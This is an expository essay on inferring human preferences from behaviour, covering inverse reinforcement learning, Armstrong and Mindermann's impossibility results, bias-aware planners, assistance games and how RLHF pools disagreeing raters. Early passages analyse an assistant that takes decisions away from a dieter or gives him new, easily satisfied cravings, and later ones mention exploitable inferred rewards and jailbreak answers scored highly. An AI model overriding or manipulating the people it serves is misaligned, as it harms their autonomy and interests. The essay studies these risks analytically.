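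The proof pairs each possible reward function R with its reverse, 1 − R, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some distortion makes the two look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way either way. If it collects a total of G over t steps under R, it collects t − G under the reverse. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could get under R. The agent's regret is M − G if R is true and G − m if the reverse is true. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy, so the larger of the two is at least half of that.

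Suppose the dieter's assistant puts either cake or salad in the fridge on each of 30 nights. If he wants cake, cake is worth 1 and salad 0; if he wants salad, the values are reversed. An assistant that always chooses cake has a regret of 0 if he wants cake and 30 if he wants salad. If it chooses cake on half the nights, its regret is 15 either way, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the man's behaviour replaces the unreliable signal. They also describe the potential regret as near-maximal, which is accurate for an assistant that acts fully on one reward function, but an assistant that hedges can limit its regret to half the maximum.

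This result is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, most of which no human has ever had. Everitt and colleagues say it is unsurprising because they allowed any relationship between the reward signal and the true reward, and they take it as a reason to specify that relationship. They obtain some positive results when they limit how many states can give false readings.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even an assistant that finds the right pair (p, R) may have reason to interfere with the person it serves. Suppose it correctly concludes that the dieter wants to lose weight but plans badly. It can then get him more of what he wants by taking his decisions away from him, because nothing in the pair represents his interest in running his own life. If it also gives some small probability to readings on which a manipulated man really wants whatever he has been manipulated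 into doing, it may also have reason to give him new cravings that are very easy to satisfy.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help

Choosing the simplest planner and reward function that fit the dieter's behaviour may not solve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, because some absurd pairs are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using the length of the shortest program, the same measure of complexity that Lattimore and Hutter use when they favour simplicity.

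The table lists five readings of the dieter, all compatible with everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling dieter | Values health a lot and cake a little | Plans fairly well by day and gives in at night |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns his actual policy whatever the reward function |
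| Greedy | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed dieter | The struggling dieter's rewards with the sign changed | Changes the sign back, then plans as the struggling dieter does |

On the indifferent reading, he eats cake but has no preference for or against it. On the greedy reading, he wants whatever he does, so he wants both to eat cake at night and to complain about his weight, and neither is a mistake. On the anti-greedy reading, he hates everything he does and always does the worst possible thing.

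The shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most a small number of bits, c, longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. This is because any program that outputs a compatible pair can be extended to output a degenerate one. One short instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

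The size of c depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the struggling dieter and every other pair takes a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their proposition for "reasonable" languages, in which the steps just described add at most c bits, and they leave how small c must be to intuition. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages can express these steps in a few lines. Anyone who chose an odd language to avoid the proposition's conclusion would have to explain why that language was the right one for describing people.

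A pair that is close to the simplest can still get far less weight than the simplest one, because a typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. If the struggling dieter were the simplest compatible pair and the greedy pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would give the struggling dieter about a million times as much weight. So the proposition leaves open whether a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair, which depends on whether the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

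A dieter would behave in the same way if he had the opposite preferences and planned against them. For any planner p and reward function R, the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), where −p is a planner that changes the sign of the reward function before planning. Adding the two sign changes takes only a short instruction, so in a reasonable language the descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits, however complicated the person is. Applying the same instruction again restores the original pair, so if it lengthens one description, it shortens the other. Simplicity might favour one pair by a few bits, but the proof gives no reason to expect that pair to be the true one. Confusing the two is the most harmful mistake an assistant could make, because it would then try to make the dieter ill. We could rule out the reversed preferences by assuming that people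 usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Few would object to that assumption about planners, but we can't learn it from the dieter's behaviour.

Other measures of simplicity don't change much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length might penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring them to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the dieter is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

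### Whether the true pair is complex

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They could hardly prove it, because "true" here means that the pair agrees with human judgments about rationality, which nobody has formally defined. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

They first point out that a realistic pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. For the dieter, that means how much of each slice he eats for pleasure and how much in error, and how the proportions change when he is tired or has guests. The pair also has to capture how the strength of a bias varies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner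 would have to reproduce that difference.

Another argument is that behaviour lacks much of the information needed to work out what a person wants, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what was rational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle in choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of a person's wants and rationality that settles all such questions therefore also contains information about whoever settled them. People have been thinking about human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to wants.

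Critics of the paper have replied that these arguments show only that the true pair is complex. The conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and that program might be complex too. If the dieter's brain contains something like a desire for health and a faulty planner, the shortest description of his behaviour might include both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would need the same description plus something to disguise it. The critics add that a similar argument would count against physics. Someone could always propose that the universe began as an empty void and that the only law is a complete list of everything that has happened since. Physicists ignore this theory, and its complexity seems to be a good reason to do so.

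The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists want to predict what happens, or would happen, under various conditions, and the dieter's policy already contains all of that information about him. The remaining disagreement is about which part of him to call the goal and which part the failure, and I don't expect a brain to have a clean boundary between the two. But the critics are right that the conjecture is unproved. If it is false, we could perhaps use simplicity to rule out the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs, leaving only the reversed dieter to exclude by assumption.

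### The assumptions people share

A common objection is that human values may be simple and people fairly good at pursuing them, so an observer who assumed both could work out what they want, but this method fails when people make systematic mistakes. Simplicity alone favours the explanation that a person wants nothing, so the method depends mostly on the assumption that people are good at pursuing their values. If a dieter eats cake every night, an observer who assumes that he usually gets what he wants will conclude that he wants cake.

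A more natural objection is that people work out each other's wants all the time. The dieter's wife probably knows whether he wants to lose weight. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must rely on more than observation and a preference for simple explanations. They must also make normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake and can't be learned from behaviour alone. The wife assumes that regret the next morning is a sign of a mistake, that people have less self-control when tired, and that a man who hides the wrapper is ashamed.

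Armstrong develops this reply in a blog post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Either she wants money and expects to win, or she wants to charm Bob by losing to him and expects to lose. Armstrong argues that if we watched her elsewhere, for example when she confides in a friend or catches sight of Bob's cards, we would interpret those scenes with assumptions we already hold about people. An agent could want Bob but act in every situation like someone who wants money, though she wouldn't be human by our usual standards. Because people's assumptions about each other are so similar, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests extracting those assumptions and giving them to the machine.

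One commenter on the post objected that we would also have to infer the method people use to interpret each other from what they do, so it is no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but did not think identifying it was impossible. He suggests looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for Alice that both call in this hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who can read the code can see which Alice wants money, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so someone would first have to work out what its parts represent.

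Armstrong uses clickbait to show how these assumptions enter ordinary engineering. To remove it from a social media feed, a company's programmers might label some examples, train a network to find similar posts, correct its errors and repeat. They could use the same procedure to find photographs of dogs. But clickbait is roughly whatever people tend to click on even though, on reflection, they would not want to see it, so each label is a judgment about a stranger's preferences. When the programmers correct an "obvious mistake", they add a normative assumption, often without noticing. The filter may still work well, because most users would have made the same judgments.

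It is unclear how many labelled examples a machine would need to tell biases from preferences. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that the recorded behaviour of everyone on Earth, along with every book on psychology, would not be enough by itself. A machine could treat all of it as more behaviour to predict, including a dieter's diary entry about his weak will. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples would teach the machine to read the diary as evidence of what the dieter wants, and it could then use the rest of human writing too. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The effect of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay for chocolate is formally much like a taste for chocolate, and a machine that learned to distinguish those two might still misjudge what the dieter wants.

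Armstrong leans towards the optimistic scenario because people's assumptions are similar. They are very similar compared with the range of possible minds, but less so between two cultures that explain the same action differently, or between the dieter's doctor and a friend who thinks he should enjoy his cake. A universal model depends most on shared assumptions in cases like these. If developers label eating cake every night as a lapse, a model that applies their label to everyone will also try to correct the habit in people who have simply decided that they like cake.

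## How inverse reinforcement learning fills the gap with assumptions

We cannot tell from the dieter's behaviour alone how he turns wants into actions, so every working method of inverse reinforcement learning needs another source for this process, called his planner. Either the designers assume a planner, or a program learns one from cases in which somebody already knows the reward. An assistant can also leave the question open and look for actions with tolerable results whatever he wants.

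### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is that people usually choose well and sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. This is called noisy or Boltzmann rationality. In situation s, the probability that the person takes action a is

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β the person almost always picks the best action. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of the reward. The designers assume the formula, and the program searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

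These methods can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a study that fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly know where they are going and want to get there, so their mistakes probably look much like noise.

The dieter's mistakes do not average out. Suppose he eats cake on 25 of 30 nights and salad on the other five. The odds are 5 to 1, so with β = 1 the program estimates that cake is worth ln 5, or about 1.6, more than salad. If he preferred salad, the formula would give salad a better than even chance each night, and the chance of 25 or more nights of cake would be less than 1 in 6,000. Another month of the same behaviour would strengthen the program's evidence for the wrong answer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues,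 2025) cites a general version of this failure from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). An observer who assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other.

Economists use the same formula with a different explanation. In their models, according to Rawat and Rust, the person always makes the best choice, which looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person takes into account. The dieter would then have had a good reason for each of his five salads, such as a large lunch. Some machine-learning methods instead treat the randomness as error, so the salads would be mistakes. Both explanations give the same predictions, but an assistant that corrected mistakes would take away his salads only under the second.

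### Writing a bias into the planner

Designers who suspect a particular bias can build it into their model of how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 today. Thirty days earlier, the same person would have preferred to wait for the $110, because $110 after 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 after 30 days counts for $3.23. People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them when the temptation is close.

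Evans and colleagues use examples of people walking to lunch on a small grid. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A model that assumes people plan optimally apart from random noise gives both routes a very low probability. Evans and colleagues' program also allows for noise, but it weighs every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise within fixed ranges. Assuming Alice is not just very erratic, the program infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

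In another test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%, whereas a version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. A program that explicitly models a bias can therefore infer that someone prefers what they choose less often, as the dieter's assistant must.

To check that such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people. They report that 54% thought the walker preferred the café, and take this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. People's explanations for Beth's detour included that she was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed, and that she felt like a long walk. The program could represent the false belief, but it had no term for enjoying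 a walk, so it would tend to attribute a detour taken for pleasure to avoiding doughnuts.

Any bias or taste that the designers leave out of their list can cause a similar mistake. In choosing the list, they also decide some questions before the program sees any data. They count Alice's change of mind as giving in to temptation, though she might have discovered at the shop window that she wanted a doughnut.

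### Learning the planner from known rewards

Designers can collect examples of people pursuing known rewards instead of writing down the biases. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Shah and co-authors proposed in 2019. It uses many such examples to train a neural network, built to resemble a planning algorithm, to predict a person's policy from their reward function. To infer a new person's reward function, the program searches for one from which the network would produce that person's policy. The method assumes that the new person plans like the people in the examples, and that the network can represent their way of planning. Nobody has extended it beyond small worlds whose states fit in a table.

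Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains a network to predict how much reward a situation would bring, directly from recordings of behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the recordings showed the arm only reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the recorded behaviour made no progress towards the goal.

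The labels also solve the problem of the reversed dieter, who wants the opposite of what he seems to want. In a simpler task, some recordings showed the arm heading for a wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The program still learned near-optimal policies if the goal could be inferred from the wrong place, because the training examples showed how the two were related.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average true reward of everyone who behaves in the observed way. No method can do better on average from the same evidence, but that may not be good enough for a particular person. Suppose that, of 100 people who eat cake every night, 60 want the cake (a reward of 1) and 40 want to stop (a reward of −1). The average is 0.2, so an assistant would keep cake in the house for all of them and be wrong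 about 40.

The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Meeting this requirement in the experiments took many labels. The full training set had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. On a harder version of the pick-and-place task, cutting the set to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 78% to 2%. When the labels missed situations a robot might get into, the program sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

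The labels came from the simulator, where the experimenters had written the reward function. There is no such record for the dieter. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from occasional annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions, and call this an open problem. These are all behaviour too, so someone has to decide what a frown over a plate of salad means. Experimenters could instead watch the dieter play games with known rewards to learn how he plans, but they would then have to assume that he makes the same kinds of mistakes when choosing food.

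### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One of its models assumes that the viewer applies the noisy-rationality formula to estimated rewards, which approach the true ones over time. An observer who knows β can then recover the differences in reward by counting choices, because the early experiments matter less and less. This works only because the viewer never settles on thrillers alone. If the viewer's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, then with β = 1 a thriller is worth 0.7 more than a comedy and 1.8 more than a documentary.

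The normative assumption is that later choices are better informed than earlier ones. This is plausible for films but would be a bad way to interpret a habit that gets stronger. If the dieter began with a slice of cake a week and now has one every night, the observer would conclude that he had gradually discovered how much he likes cake.

### Separating wants from beliefs

The dieter may be wrong about the facts. If he believes the cake contains no sugar, he could want to lose weight, plan perfectly and still eat it every night. Economists have studied what it takes to separate beliefs from preferences, and Rawat and Rust count the unknowns. If a person has two possible actions in each of ten situations, ten probabilities completely describe the person's behaviour. The person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about consequences add up to 211 unknown numbers, even if the observer already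 knows one reward in each situation.

The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match how often things actually happen. Researchers can then estimate those beliefs by studying the world. If they also know the discount factor and the reward of one action in each situation, they can calculate the other rewards from behaviour. But a model can fit the behaviour well even if its assumptions are wrong. For example, a reward function that gives each action the logarithm of its observed probability always fits perfectly. This is close to the greedy reading, on which the dieter wants whatever he does.

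Researchers can also infer beliefs from behaviour when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assumed servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about where to aim. The study attributed their imperfect play to mistaken beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that some beliefs remain undetermined even when the reward is known. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects its patients. If the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, an observer may not be able to predict which treatment the system will choose, because different beliefs about the causes of the disease would explain all its past choices.

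Models that assume rational expectations have still made good predictions. Rawat and Rust cite cases in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is better evidence than predicting withheld choices made under the same circumstances, because two reward functions that explain the same behaviour can give different predictions when circumstances change. But these tests cover the reward function and the planner together, and a different pair could have made the same predictions.

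### Which errors in the planner matter

No assumed planner will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong the inferred reward function can be as a result. They use a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions picked at random are almost always about 0.5 apart.

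A wrong value of β does no harm by this measure, because halving β doubles every inferred difference in reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. The error would affect comparisons of how strongly two people want something, but not an assistant that serves one person.

A wrong discount factor can be much more serious. Suppose the dieter runs every evening, and a program assumes that his discount factor is 0.9 a day. He might enjoy running, with a reward of 1 tonight and nothing tomorrow. Or he might hate running but love how he feels the next day, with rewards of −3.5 tonight and 5 tomorrow. Both total 1, because −3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 1, so his behavior fits both explanations equally well. But if his real discount factor is 0.6, the second set of rewards totals −0.5, and a man with those rewards would stay at home. The program could still choose that set, and an assistant that used it with the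 correct discount factor would talk him out of a run he enjoys.

Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind are possible however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one. In any environment where actions make a difference, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary a lot, so the error in practice may not be small.

The same is true of errors about what the person expects to happen. Suppose a man orders the dessert of the day, and the program assumes he thinks cake and fruit are equally likely. His order is then consistent with valuing cake at 3 and fruit at −1, or the reverse, since the average is 1 either way. If he actually expects cake nine times out of ten, the averages are 2.6 and −0.6, so he would order only if he likes cake.

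Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Someone who chooses cake on 50.1% of nights and someone who chooses it on 49.9% behave almost identically, but under noisy rationality they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner that responds continuously to rewards has this problem, even if all reward functions have the same overall size.

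These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The distance also ignores how much a mistake would matter, which is little for someone nearly indifferent to cake. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could rule out the troublesome reward functions in advance, as long as they keep the true one. For the runner, this would mean rejecting large rewards that almost cancel out. If the program's discount factor were wrong by only 0.01, rewards would have to be as extreme as −179 and 200 to turn a total of 1 into −1, and designers could safely reject those. They couldn't safely reject −3.5 and 5, because those rewards fairly describe many people who run.

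Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors covers planners that discount at a constant rate. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, so it is unclear how much Evans and colleagues' more realistic planner would help.

### Acting well without knowing the reward

An assistant may not need to know which reward function is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function compatible with the evidence (the feasible set) and choose the action whose worst possible loss over that set is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick one member of the set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth.

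An assistant could apply this rule to the dieter without deciding whether he is biased. In the experiment that varied how many fit days he got for not eating his cake, his choices implied that cake is worth 2.4 to 3.1 fit days if he plans rationally, and 1.2 to 1.5 if he is present-biased. Suppose that not eating tonight's cake would bring him two fit days, worth 1.7 after discounting. Hiding the cake could leave him up to 1.4 fit days worse off, if cake is worth 3.1. Leaving it out could leave him at most 0.5 worse off, if cake is worth 1.2. An assistant following the rule would therefore leave it out. If the assistant can choose at random, it would hide the cake about one evening in four, which reduces the worst expected loss to less than 0.4.

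Somebody still has to choose which planners to consider. If the assistant must also allow for reversed versions of these dieters, hiding the cake and leaving it out both have a worst-case loss of 1.4, and the experiment no longer gives a reason to prefer either. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss that remains even with the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If it is too high, they recommend collecting more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee.

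*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) narrows the feasible set by combining evidence from several imperfect people. Someone states an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, and the program keeps only the reward functions under which everybody stays within their limit. Adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the people's behaviour is varied enough, the program can recover the right set even if none of them acts nearly optimally. A reward function that values everything equally always remains in the set, so the program needs an extra rule to exclude it.

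This method depends on the stated limits being true, since one that is too strict may exclude the real reward function. It also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. If one man eats cake and another eats salad because their tastes differ, the method will treat the difference as error. The method therefore cannot pool evidence from different people in a universal model of individual preferences, though it could combine observations of one person when he is rested, tired or with friends.

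The assistant could also ask. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and co-authors formalised this situation in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or an assistance game. A person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine therefore has a reason to learn from the person's actions, and the person has a reason to choose informative ones, such as pointing at the salad. If the machine is uncertain enough, it does better by asking before it acts, or by letting the person stop it.

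Suppose the assistant assigns an 80% chance that hiding tonight's cake would gain the dieter 0.5 fit days, and a 20% chance that it would cost him 1.4. Hiding it without asking gains 0.12 fit days on average. Asking first and doing what he says gains 0.4 on average if he always answers correctly. But if he answers wrongly more than 41% of the time, the assistant would do better to hide the cake without asking. He might well be that unreliable with the cake in front of him. The assistant could ask him in the morning instead, but that assumes his morning answers reflect what he wants better than his evening ones.

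### Whether one set of assumptions could serve everyone

Large language models could be a practical source of the missing assumptions, because developers train them on a lot of writing in which people explain each other's behaviour. A developer could describe the dieter's evenings to a language model, ask what he wants, and use the answers as labels for supervised reward inference. The answers would probably reflect the assumptions that Armstrong thinks people share.

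Even a language model that reproduced these judgments perfectly would be only as good as the judgments. Its labels would be useful when people agree about what someone wants. When they split as evenly as Evans and colleagues' judges did, it could at best report the split, and a developer who used the majority answer as the label would hide the disagreement. Optimising against such labels is also risky. Schwarzer and colleagues' program sometimes inferred exploitable rewards even from perfect labels, and a language model's labels would contain errors.

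Some normative assumptions could apply to nearly everyone, such as that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed dieter. Others apply only to some people, such as that eating a doughnut on the way to a café is a lapse. Evans and colleagues' program can allow for both kinds of person by estimating how strong a bias is in each individual. Only the list of possible biases and their initial probabilities then have to be the same for everyone. But when someone's behaviour fits two readings equally well, the initial probabilities determine the answer, and those come from assumptions about other people.

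The dieter could supply some of the assumptions himself by marking the evenings in the past month that he considers lapses. An assistant that used his marks would be assuming that he is the best judge of his own mistakes. Many people would accept that assumption more readily than a developer's opinion about whether eating cake was a mistake.

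## What happens when one reward function is fitted to everyone

Developers usually train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them, rarely asking each user which of their choices were mistakes. This shared reward function is the most literal kind of universal model. Because people disagree, it cannot be right about everyone. In general, it also doesn't describe what people want on average or what most of them prefer, either of which could still make it useful.

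### From many raters to one reward

In RLHF, a language model writes two answers to each question, and a rater picks the better one. The developers pool all the raters' choices and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward function to them, ignoring who made which choice. They then train the language model to maximise this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but in theory ranks answers the same way.

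*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted rewards as those of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices. This person represents only the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the assistant does not learn society's preferences.

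Suppose 70% of cancer patients prefer an answer with a percentage (A) to a gentle answer without one (B), but only by 1 unit of reward. The other 30% prefer B by 4 units.

| Patients | Share | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone together | 100% | −0.5 on average | 51.7% |

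People choose A in 51.7% of the pooled comparisons, because 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517. The reward function that best fits these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07, so the assistant learns to give percentages. But B is better by 0.5 on average across people, because 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

A stronger minority preference would hardly change the outcome. If the 30% preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the patients as a group would still choose A 51.2% of the time. People who prefer B by 4 units already choose it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference could raise that rate by only about 2 percentage points.

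*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example about an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

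### What the pooled reward measures

With more than two answers, the pooled reward also depends on which answers people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reward ranks answers by what voting theory calls their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. When the Bradley–Terry model fits as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate against all the others equals its observed win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so rewards and win rates rank the answers in the same order.

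The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward function that can take any shape. Real reward models are less flexible, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result doesn't carry over to rewards that are linear in an answer's features.

Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Three of the five people therefore prefer blue to either other colour. But red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the pooled reward favours red. Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three blue supporters pretended to like red least, red would win only 4 comparisons and blue would come first.

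Pooling can also favour compromises that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) considers three equally common types of reader. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33. Medium ones average only 1 but win 50.3% of their comparisons with either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason some assistants feel like "the safe average".

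The ranking can depend on how often the developers show an answer that nobody likes best. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about which of two answers is best, and both rank a third answer between them. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled ranking of the other two. To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking, and for 136 it could change the top-ranked option. These counts rely on an assumed model of choice because the people surveyed did not compare pairs of options.

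Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one 4% of the time. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 25% for one trained on both. The pooled data did not show which question each rater had answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

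They also identify a case in which pooling does rank answers by their average reward. Suppose each person's reward for an answer is the average reward plus a personal deviation, and the deviations for different answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The difference between two deviations is then equally likely to favour either answer, so most people prefer the answer with the higher average reward. The 70/30 population doesn't meet this condition because its disagreement is lopsided, with many people slightly preferring one answer and a smaller group strongly preferring the other.

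### Aiming for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that if an assistant must behave the same way towards everyone, it should maximise the average reward. They assume that people fall into types, each with its own reward function, and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so a method of combining the types' rewards gives a definite ranking only if such constants don't affect it. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement.

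A rule that helps whoever is worst off can change its pick even when nobody's choices change. Suppose the assistant can give response A or B. The majority's rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, and the minority's are 10 for A and 14 for B. The lowest reward is 2 under A and 1 under B, so the rule picks A. Subtracting 10 from both of the minority's rewards leaves all their choices the same, but the lowest reward is now 0 under A and 1 under B, so the rule picks B.

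Shirali and colleagues choose the weighted sum that counts everyone equally, though they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their argument also works only if everyone's rewards are in the same unit, and people's choices alone do not provide a common unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

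Even if the average is the right target, anonymous comparisons do not determine it. If every patient preferred A by 0.07, they would also choose A 51.7% of the time. A learner would get the same data from this population, where the average favours A, as from the 70/30 one, where it favours B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to a wide class of choice models. Some of the recorded choices may not reflect preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that when people have to pick a winner, a better estimator cannot separate real disagreement from forced choices between answers that people consider equal or cannot compare.

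*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) presents a method that does recover the ranking by average utility from pooled data, under assumptions the paper calls mild. The method changes only the loss function used to fit the rewards. In simulations with digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people, its ranking differed from the population's true preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs, because no method could tell the two patient populations apart, so the assumptions must exclude at least one of them.

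Knowing which answers came from the same person would distinguish the two populations. Asking the Dutch patients twice would likewise have shown whether they really differed. If every patient preferred A by 0.07, about 50% would give the same answer twice, compared with 71% in the 70/30 population. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people differ, then apply an approximate correction to DPO.

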